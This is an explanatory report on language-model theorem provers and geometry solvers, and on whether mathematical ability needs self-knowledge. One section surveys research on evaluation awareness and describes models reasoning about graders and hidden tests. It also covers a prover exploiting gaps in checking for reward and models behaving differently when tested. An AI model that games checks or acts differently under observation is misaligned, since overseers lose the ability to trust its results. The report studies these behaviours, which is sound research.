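# Language-model theorem provers and whether mathematical ability comes with self-knowledge

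## Machine-checked proof and four kinds of self-knowledge

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) dates the first attempts to the 1950s, by Allen Newell and other pioneers of artificial intelligence. For most of the time since then, the field has produced purpose-built solvers, which handle one kind of problem and contain little more than some rules of logic and a way of searching. Since 2025, most of the leading results have come from general-purpose language models, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked what they are, these models usually answer that they are AI systems and often name the company that made them, whereas a purpose-built solver can't process the question.

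Some systems now have both mathematical ability and information about themselves, but it is not obvious whether the ability requires the information. The answer depends on how the systems work and on what "self-knowledge" means, since the term covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many of these systems write their proofs as code for a proof assistant, software that checks every step. The most important one for this report is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a shared Lean library of definitions and theorems that anyone can reuse.

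A tiny example shows nearly everything a newcomer needs. The claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof takes one line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses the same example, and starts by defining "even":

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k
```

In words, a natural number a is even if there exists a k with a = 2k. The theorem and its proof can then look like this:

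```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2
  exists m + n
  rw [hm, hn]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The two lines after the word `theorem` give the statement, with names (`h1`, `h2`) for its two assumptions. Each of the last five lines is a tactic, a single command that changes the list of goals still to prove. Lean displays the state of the proof after every one of them:

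| Tactic | Facts now available | Goal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `h1 : IsEven a`, `h2 : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1` | `hm : a = 2 * m`, `h2 : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2` | `hm : a = 2 * m`, `hn : b = 2 * n` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `exists m + n` | the same | `a + b = 2 * (m + n)` |
| `rw [hm, hn]` | the same | `2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n)` |
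| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | the same | none |

The `obtain` lines use the assumptions that a and b are even to get numbers m and n with a = 2m and b = 2n. The `exists` line supplies m + n as the number whose double should equal a + b. The `rw` ("rewrite") lines replace a and b with 2m and 2n, then multiply out the bracket using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides of the equation are then identical, so Lean closes the goal. Only `exists m + n` takes any invention. Most of the difficulty in research mathematics is in steps like this, where someone has to come up with the right object or intermediate claim.

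The table contains numbers, equations and claims about evenness, but nothing about who or what is choosing the tactics, how long the attempt has lasted, or what happens if it fails. A student, a search program from the 1990s and a language model would all face the same six states. A program that can choose a good tactic for each state can therefore do this whole job with no information about itself. Hard theorems may be different, because a prover may have to work for days and decide what to try first, but any need for self-knowledge would still have to come from outside the formal problem.

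The checking doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof either. As the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, a complete record of the argument in its underlying logic, and passes it to the kernel. Lean's reference manual describes the kernel as a minimal program that only checks proof terms. Even if a tactic has a bug or the prover is guessing at random, the worst outcome, according to the manual, is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof".

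The kernel does not check that a theorem means what its reader thinks it means. If someone accidentally leaves the 2 out of the definition, `IsEven a` means "there exists a k with a = k". Every number then counts as even, the theorem is still provable, and the kernel accepts a proof that has nothing to do with evenness. The manual's chapter on validating proofs separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. A smaller problem is the keyword `sorry`, which closes any goal without proof. Lean's editor can mark a theorem as successful even when it depends on an earlier theorem whose proof contains `sorry`. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes this.

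The same chapter treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code. In its strictest procedure, a person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. This guards against nearly everything except a mistake in the trusted statement.

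Ordinary mathematics has to be translated into this language, which for a long time took a prohibitive amount of work. The Indian Express reports the mathematician Tom Hales's estimate that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Autoformalisation is the use of machines to do this translation. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Claude followed a simplified form of Andrew Wiles's existing proof, so the achievement was in translation. The kernel will not catch some translation errors. The newspaper also describes a preprint arguing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper.

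### How a language model comes to do mathematics

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and the first stage of training is pretraining. The developer takes a very large body of text and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss

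$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that in fact came next. After "the sum of two even numbers is", a network that gives "even" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, and a network that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The formula makes no reference to mathematics or to the network, so everything depends on the text. A broad collection from the web will include textbooks, forum arguments about homework and files of Lean code. It will also include a great deal of writing about AI. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with three more questions.

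Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. For an assistant, developers typically train on sample conversations with helpful, correct replies, then on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The model usually learns to introduce itself at this stage, because the sample conversations include questions like "who are you?" with the answer the company wants. For a mathematical specialist, developers can instead train the base model on worked solutions or Lean proofs, with no such conversations. Two models built from the same base can therefore describe themselves quite differently even though they have seen mostly the same text.

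Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, often forms part of post-training, and proof assistants are unusually good sources of reward. The model receives a statement x and writes a proof y. Lean checks it, and the reward R is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. In the simplest version the training procedure moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

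which raises the probability of the attempts that worked. If the model makes 100 attempts and Lean accepts three, the update favours those three. If Lean rejects all 100, the model learns nothing from that theorem, so developers need a supply of problems that starts easy and gets harder by degrees. Chen and Jiang describe the resulting division of labour as exploration by the AI and verification by Lean. No human has to read the attempts, which is what makes millions of them affordable.

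This reward depends only on the statement and the proof, so it does not directly encourage self-knowledge, though it seems possible that it does so indirectly. A model rewarded only for finishing within a fixed length of output might learn to keep track of how much it has left. A model could also learn to exploit a gap in the checking procedure, since doing so earns the same reward as a real proof. This is a good practical reason for the manual's stricter checks.

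### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Identity knowledge is a model's knowledge that it is an AI system or a language model. A model shows it if, after proving that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is asked "Who wrote this proof?" and answers "A language model did." This knowledge consists of one fact or a few related facts, which a model can hold in the same way it holds the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru.

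Situational awareness is broader, covering knowledge of how one was made and whether one is currently in training, under test, or in ordinary use. A model would show it in mathematics if it met an Olympiad problem, recognised the wording from a well-known set of test questions, and concluded that it was probably being tested. Outside mathematics, a system that can spot a test can behave differently during it. The use within mathematics is less clear, but a solver who knows that a question comes from a test can infer that it has an answer of reasonable length, as people sitting exams routinely do.

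Self-assessment means judging whether one's own answer is right and what one is able to solve. A model uses it when it writes a ten-step proof, doubts step seven, and reworks that step before handing anything in. Researchers can put a number on part of it through calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns a probability p of being correct, a fraction p are correct:

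$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

This ability looks much closer to mathematical skill than the previous two. A prover that can't tell a sound argument from a broken one will build on its own mistakes. Still, an outside checker can catch some of these mistakes. When the kernel inspects every proof, a system can produce 999 bad proofs and one good one and lose only time.

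A planning self-model is a representation of one's own future actions, limits and resources, used to organise long work. Suppose a model has eight hours to prove a theorem and can keep only a limited amount of text in view. It plans to prove the hardest lemma first, save the result to a file because its earlier work will drop out of view, and reserve the last hour for checking. Each part of this plan depends on an estimate of what the model itself can do.

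These kinds of self-knowledge have to stay separate because a system can have one without the others, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, a program could have two small networks trained only on Lean, one that proposes tactics and one that reads a proof state and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. The second network judges the program's own unfinished proofs, possibly very well, so the program has a limited but useful form of self-assessment. But it contains no information about being an AI or about the proofs being its own. The network scores the program's proofs only because the programmers connected the parts that way, and it would score a stranger's proof in exactly the same way. A system can also plan without any information about what it is. Chess programs have long divided their remaining time among the moves still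 to come, and they contain no information about being programs. Conversely, a chatbot can tell every user that it is a large language model and be very bad at telling which of its proofs are correct.

### What would show that self-knowledge is needed

The question interests AI safety researchers because a system that schemed against its developers would have to represent, at the least, that it has developers, that they may be testing it, and that its own behaviour affects what they do next. A strong solver with none of that information could still produce proofs that a machine can check, so people might get the mathematics with much less of the danger. Whether anyone can build such a solver depends on whether the mathematics requires the missing knowledge.

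In this section, a kind of self-knowledge is necessary at a given level of mathematics if no system can reach that level without it. It is incidental in a particular system if the system has it and would do just as well without it. It can also fall between the two, helping a system without being irreplaceable, as self-assessment does when no outside checker is available.

The claim that a given kind of self-knowledge is necessary for mathematical ability is the easier one to refute, because one strong solver that lacks it shows that it is not necessary at that level, for that sort of problem. The oldest good example predates neural provers. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and the question stayed open for some sixty years. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that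 a program called EQP found a proof on 10 October 1996 after a search of about eight days. EQP had none of the four kinds of self-knowledge. McCune used other programs to check its result, with EQP's proof guiding a second prover, Otter, to a more detailed version, which a very simple checking program then confirmed. But EQP worked only with equations, and the Robbins problem suited a long blind search, so the example leaves the harder levels open. The absence of a counterexample at those levels would also prove little, because companies build general-purpose models for commercial reasons and few people have tried to build the alternative at the same scale.

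Correlation across systems is much weaker evidence. If the strongest provers of 2026 all know that they are language models, that shows only that strength and identity knowledge occur together. Both could result from training on large amounts of broad text by a company that wants to sell an assistant. Newer systems also have more computing power and better training methods, and either would produce the same pattern.

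The best test is a controlled removal, in which researchers train two systems that differ only in whether they have a given kind of self-knowledge, then compare their mathematics. Filtering out text about AI also removes machine-learning papers, which are full of mathematics, so a fair comparison needs another run that removes the same amount of unrelated technical text. Researchers also have to check that the knowledge is gone, since a model may infer it from the remaining text. For self-assessment, there may be no text to filter out. The practical substitute is to stop a model from reviewing its drafts, which blocks use of the ability without removing it. Training a leading model twice is very expensive, so removals mostly happen in small models, where researchers could not detect the benefit of self-knowledge that only helps on week-long problems.

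## What language models know about themselves and where it comes from

Chatbots identify themselves as AI systems much more reliably than they name their model or developer. When shown records of conversations and asked which came from tests, they do clearly better than chance. Finding out whether a model uses any of this information while it works on a problem is harder, and the main studies that have tried used safety scenarios and programming tasks, not mathematics.

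### Three sources of identity knowledge

A base model learns about language models from what people have written about them. Suppose "OpenAI" follows the words "I am a language model trained by" 70% of the time in its pretraining text. The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies, so the network learns to give "OpenAI" a probability of about 70% after those words, even if a different company is training it. The text also predates the model, so it may include thousands of pages about earlier models and almost nothing about this one. Training a model without this kind of knowledge has to start with filtering such text out.

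The sample conversations used in post-training then supply the missing facts. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that models get their identity wrong mainly when developers do this badly. They say a language model has no built-in sense of which model it is, so without explicit training on its identity it falls back on patterns from pretraining, which are full of references to other models. This explanation is an inference, because they studied finished models and did not train any themselves, but it fits the arithmetic above.

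A model can also learn its identity from its system prompt, the instructions that a company places before each conversation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that the web versions of the models it studied all seemed to have identity wording in these instructions. The researchers then asked models misleading questions, such as asking an OpenAI model which version of Claude it was, reasoning that a model aware of its identity should correct the questioner. `chatgpt-4o-latest` was often confused when queried through the API, the interface that programmers use to send text to a model directly, although it was supposedly the same model as the one on the website. Google's `gemini-2.0-flash` had similar trouble. The researchers also used the prompt to give models false identities, and the models' preferences between AI companies tended to follow the assigned name.

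Some of what a chatbot appears to know about itself comes from a sentence in its system prompt, which the operator can delete. This matters for experiments on mathematics because removing the system prompt is easy, but removing what the model learned in training may require retraining it.

### Models that name the wrong maker

Li, Zhuang and colleagues built a tool that collected each model's documentation, asked the model questions such as "Who are you?", and compared the outputs of different models. Seven of the 27 models misstated their identity. The researchers also collected cases reported by users. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it, and sent a user who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 over the API, as one would expect if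 the GPT models described in its training text were mostly its predecessors.

Such answers make people suspect that one company has repackaged another's model. iFlytek denied this and blamed widely shared training data. The output comparison supports such denials in general, because the confused models' answers were distributed clearly differently from those of the models they claimed to be. Li, Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models were hallucinating (producing fluent false statements). I think this is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against partial borrowing.

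If a developer trains a model on another model's answers, the new model could learn the other model's self-introductions and might still answer most questions in its own way.

*Just Ask* (2026), a paper mostly about extracting hidden system prompts, suggests that models borrow some of their claims about themselves from training data. Of the 41 models it tested, 11 (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some named different companies depending on how they were questioned. The paper suggests that text from these laboratories dominates the data other developers use for fine-tuning. The share of confused models is close to the 2024 figure, but the two studies tested different models in different ways, so comparing them can't show whether the problem is getting better.

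In all these cases, the wrong answer was still the name of an AI model or a company that makes them, and no model claimed to be a person or a search engine. The models knew they were language models but were wrong about which one they were or who made them. One would expect this if models learn both kinds of fact from text and the fact that they are language models is far more common there.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

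Asking a model its name tests very little of what it might know about its circumstances. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues tried to measure more of this with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a seven-part set of behavioural tests of whether a model knows facts about itself and can tell what situation it is in. One part, called Stages, asks the model whether a short piece of text comes from a test or from real use. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses 400 of these items, gives as an example "Could you write me a lecture about Critical Path Method (CPM)?" The model has to judge from the wording alone whether a user or a tester would write that.

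Researchers disagree about what the scores mean. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, so SAD may partly measure how capable a model is overall. Broad training could also have raised both scores separately, so the correlation does not show that one ability helps the other. The review adds that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it and describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned template. It calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted and rates the property "weakly implausible" overall.

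Models have shown weaker results on tests that require them to act on their situation than on tests that only ask about it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument, based on tests of the first kind, that its models lack the situational awareness needed for scheming. The reviewers accept that current models do not reliably discover and exploit hidden constraints on their deployment in these tasks, but they see only weak support for the larger claim that the models lack basic situational awareness. A model might fail because it uses tools badly or gives up early, and the tests would miss awareness that builds up through memory or over several sessions.

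### Telling tests from real use when asked

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, has received more attention than the rest of situational awareness because a model that behaves well only during tests would make the tests worthless. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning ordinary use, and reported the results as AUROC:

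$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}}).$$

Here $s$ is the score a model gives a transcript for how much it looks like a test, and the formula compares a random test transcript with a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model reached 0.83, and the best result on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps, was 0.95. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model fell short of a simple human baseline.

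Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the test in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use. After reading each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether an end-user would use the output or an evaluator would score it. The researchers chose each model's questions from a pool of 20, using the set that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate it is a test.

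AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models scored higher within each of the three companies' families. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, in order of release. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice by themselves, because the questions bring up testing.

Part of the score depends on which model wrote the transcript. This explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. To find out why, the researchers removed the original replies, had each judge write its own reply to the same user's message, and asked it to classify the result. The ranking reversed, so the judges had mostly been reacting to the style of the replies. The judges also interpreted the same clue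 differently. When a profit-and-loss spreadsheet task came with a note that the final message would be graded, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as clear proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 answered that real workplaces review work too.

A larger problem with treating a high AUROC as self-knowledge is that sorting transcripts is a reading task, which a person who knew the usual benchmarks could do for somebody else's model. To use the skill on itself, a model would also have to classify the conversation it is in.

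Mathematics hardly appears in this work. None of the 29 benchmarks is purely mathematical. The closest are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a multilingual exam that covers many subjects. The only batch labelled as mathematics consists of ten prompts in the real-use transcripts.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied how the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, differs between tests and real use. They recorded the activity in each of the model's 80 layers on pairs of examples, one representing a test and one representing real use, and took the average difference between the two. This difference gives a direction, called a linear probe, and the further a new prompt's activity lies along it, the higher the prompt scores as test-like. For most of their experiments, they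 used a probe built from pairs in which the model was asked whether it was being evaluated and the answer was either yes or no. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on the Stages items from SAD, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction.

The probe often classed real users' mathematics questions as tests, including one that asked for the three least common values in a short list of numbers. The researchers attributed that error to the question's resemblance to benchmark items. This is a reasonable explanation, because a tidy numerical problem with one right answer looks the same whoever asks it. If the internal signal for "test" appears for any such problem, finding it in a model that is doing mathematics is weak evidence that the model has worked out its situation.

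### What models raise on their own

The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation awareness. Prompted awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use when a researcher asks, as in the studies above. Unprompted awareness means that the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output without being asked. Only the unprompted kind suggests that a model is using the knowledge, though a model could also use it without writing it down.

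Early evidence that models might notice tests was anecdotal. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long document, remarked that an out-of-place sentence might be a joke or a test of its attention. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collect later figures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic's safety report (system card) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% over training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's measurement in which a second model read Beam's responses and flagged direct statements about being in a test. Beam made such statements about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except on jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The report warns that a model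 that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied how changing a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. They gave three open models that write out their reasoning a set of harmful requests, some with realistic details and some with obviously invented ones. They then trained a probe on passages in which a model wondered whether it was being tested, and edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that tendency. They counted how often each model then complied with harmful requests about real institutions, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University.

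| Model | Mentions being tested, unedited | Complies, unedited | Complies, awareness raised | Complies, awareness lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 22.9% | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.1% | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.3% |

The first column comes from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the others from the forgery-style tasks. All three models complied more when the edit raised their awareness, though Qwen3 only slightly. When the edit lowered it, the other two models complied less, but Qwen3 complied about twice as often. The edit may also change related habits, such as general suspicion of the user, so the table shows only that something close to test awareness affects decisions about harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when they used their probe on a model told to answer questions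 badly on purpose. Pushing along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and they suspect that the model was not using that representation for the task.

### Rewards, graders and mathematical reasoning

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to reason about being tested even when no developer teaches it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI on work with Apollo Research, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. During this training, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, the share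 stayed at zero.

Metagaming, a broader kind of reasoning, rose on both sorts of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for any reasoning about how something outside the task's story will grade, reward or monitor the model. On an impossible coding task, for example, o3 reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. In one environment, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. In a question-answering task, reasoning about evaluation rose sharply over training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would block it.

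This supports the idea that rewarding correct answers can indirectly encourage situational awareness, but it does not show that the awareness made o3 better at engineering. Metagaming was also rare in real use, appearing in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. In one test environment, it fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of capability training to 2.7% at release. The researchers cannot yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down.

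A forum comment, *Following up on our previous work on verbalized eval awareness*, reports that models reasoned a lot about graders and hidden tests when fixing bugs in a codebase, but almost never in very simple coding tasks. That pattern makes sense if models think about the grader when the task is hard and they have to guess what counts as success. In mathematics, the amount of such reasoning would then depend on the format of the proof. A model writing a Lean proof doesn't have to guess what counts as success, because the kernel's rules are public and the model can often run the check itself. It has more reason to wonder what the marker wants when it writes a proof in ordinary language for a marker it can't see.

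None of these studies reports a case in which a model's knowledge that it is an AI helped it solve a mathematical proof or contest problem, but none examined reasoning on such problems, so this is thin evidence either way. Abdelnabi and Salem's method would give a fairly direct test. Researchers could count how often a model mentions graders, tests or its own nature while it solves a set of hard problems, edit the model until it almost never does, and compare how many problems it solves before and after. An unchanged score would suggest that the model did not need this reasoning for those problems. If the score fell, researchers would still have to check that the edit had not damaged the model's mathematics in some other way, for example by weakening its habit of doubting its own steps.

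## AlphaGeometry and geometry solvers trained without human text

AlphaGeometry has never had any self-knowledge. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this Google DeepMind system, whose neural network learned only from computer-generated geometry theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students. On the same scale, an average gold medallist solves 25.9.

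### How the engine and the network take turns

AlphaGeometry consists of a symbolic engine and a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The engine derives every fact it can from a problem's assumptions. If it runs out of new facts before reaching the goal, the transformer proposes an extra point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

If AB = AC in a triangle ABC, then the angles at B and C are equal. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, translate this theorem into the system's formal language as an example. The assumption about the sides becomes `a b = a c`, and the goal becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

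The engine starts with one useful fact, AB = AC, and finds no proof. The transformer then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC, which gives the engine two more facts: BD = DC, and D lies on BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so the angles ABD and ACD are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C, and the proof is complete. Only the choice of D took invention, as with `exists m + n` in the Lean proof about even numbers.

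One part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" to everything derived so far. The other part uses algebra, writing equal angles as equations between the directions of their sides and equal ratios as equations between logarithms of lengths, then solving all the equations together. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it gets a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces anything new, usually within seconds.

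The engine can deduce only a limited number of facts from a fixed set of points, so it always stops. One could add infinitely many other points, and earlier programs chose among them with hand-written templates.

### A hundred million theorems without an author

Trinh and colleagues needed many examples of useful extra points to train the transformer, but very few human geometry proofs are machine-readable. They instead generated examples by working backwards from derived facts. A program draws a random diagram, the engine derives every fact it can, and a traceback procedure finds the assumptions and steps each fact depends on.

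Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof uses D, but the statement makes sense without it, so the program moves D from the assumptions into the proof. The result is a problem about A, B and C whose solution has to introduce D.

The researchers ran this process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained an extra point. None of the 30 test problems was among the 100 million. The transformer has 151 million parameters, not counting its input and output layers, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, compared with about 300,000 for a general-purpose tokenizer that DeepMind later tried. They trained the model first on all the theorems and then on the 9 million with extra points.

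Every training example is a formal statement about points, lines and circles. None mentions a program, company, test or user, so the transformer could not have learned from them that it is an AI system or that anyone might be testing it. When it runs, its input is the problem and the points added so far.

The surrounding program does all the planning. It allows at most 16 rounds and keeps the 512 highest-scoring partial attempts after each one, and the transformer receives no information about how many rounds remain. The score is the nearest thing to self-assessment, but it measures the probability the transformer assigned to its own output and doesn't estimate whether the proof will work, which the engine determines.

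### What the 25 problems show

The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, so the transformer's extra points accounted for the other 11 that AlphaGeometry solved. Trinh and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the source of extra points, with detailed instructions and worked examples, but this raised the number of problems solved to only 15. When GPT-4 wrote whole proofs in English, it solved none. GPT-4 had seen far more text about geometry, and about AI, than AlphaGeometry's transformer, but it had no special training for this task. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training on the 100 million theorems helped than that the lack of human text did.

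AlphaGeometry's score has some qualifications. People translated the problems into its formal language, which could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, while human contestants work in ordinary language under a time limit. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, also found that AlphaGeometry's proof of the first problem from 2020 is wrong, because one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake and count 24 solved problems instead of 25. Lean checks proofs with a separate kernel to catch errors of this kind.

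### Solvers with no neural network at all

Some programs come close to or beat AlphaGeometry without machine learning. The oldest approach is a method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, which represents the diagram with coordinates and the theorem with polynomials.

For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes h = 0 and the equality of the two angles becomes g = 0, where

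$$h = c(2x - c), \qquad g = y(c - 2x).$$

Multiplying out shows that c·g = −y·h. So whenever h is zero, g is zero too, unless c = 0, in which case B and C are the same point and there is no triangle. Wu's method generalizes this by dividing the conclusion by the assumptions, one after another. If nothing is left over, the theorem holds outside degenerate cases like c = 0, which the method lists automatically. Such a proof needs no extra points, but it gives a human reader very little idea of why the theorem is true.

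Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15, 14 of them in under five seconds each. They couldn't express four of the problems in JGEX, the geometry program they used. They then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without its transformer. With a limit of five minutes per problem, one or the other solved 21, compared with 22.9 for an average silver medallist. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so together they solved 27.

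Duan and colleagues went further in December 2025 with HAGeo, which runs entirely on ordinary processors. It keeps the engine but replaces the transformer with a few hand-written rules for choosing extra points. The rules use the diagram's numerical coordinates to find coincidences. For example, if the midpoint of a segment lies on an existing circle, HAGeo treats it as a promising point to add. HAGeo makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem and adds up to six points in each. It solved 28 of the 30 problems.

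More surprisingly, they still solved 25 problems in a control experiment that added points at random. Their faster engine probably explains much of this. It took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, so they could make many more guesses. Trinh and colleagues had solved only 18 when they combined their own engine with an older set of hand-written templates.

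Duan and colleagues also collected 409 harder problems. With 2,048 attempts each, HAGeo solved 263, a method using random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. But they ran AlphaGeometry on a single machine and had it keep 16 partial attempts per round instead of 512, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs at full strength. Of the 22 problems rated six or more out of seven for difficulty, AlphaGeometry solved none and HAGeo solved two, even with 8,192 attempts.

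These results make AlphaGeometry's transformer look less impressive than it did in 2024. They also strengthen the case that Olympiad geometry does not require self-knowledge, because a fast engine and a random number generator, neither of which contains learned knowledge, can together match a strong human contestant.

### What language models added

AlphaGeometry 2 uses the architecture and training pipeline of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Chervonyi and colleagues trained several networks to propose the points, rather than using a chatbot, and trained some of them from scratch on about 300 million synthetic theorems. They also built a faster version of the engine, extended the formal language, and ran several searches in parallel that shared the facts they proved. The system solved all 30 of the original problems and 42 of a larger set of 50, which covers every IMO geometry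 problem from 2000 to 2024. It also proved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO within 30 seconds, as part of a joint entry with AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported a silver-medal score for that entry.

| System | Source of extra points | Training data for geometry | Solved of 30 | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
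| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | none | 14 | 14 |
| Wu's method with that engine | none | none | 21 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | small transformer | 100 million theorems | 25 | 27 |
| Random points (Duan and colleagues) | chance | none | 25 | – |
| HAGeo | hand-written rules | none | 28 | – |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | several Gemini-type networks | 300 million theorems | 30 | 42 |
| InternGeometry | 32-billion-parameter language model | 13,000 examples | – | 44 |
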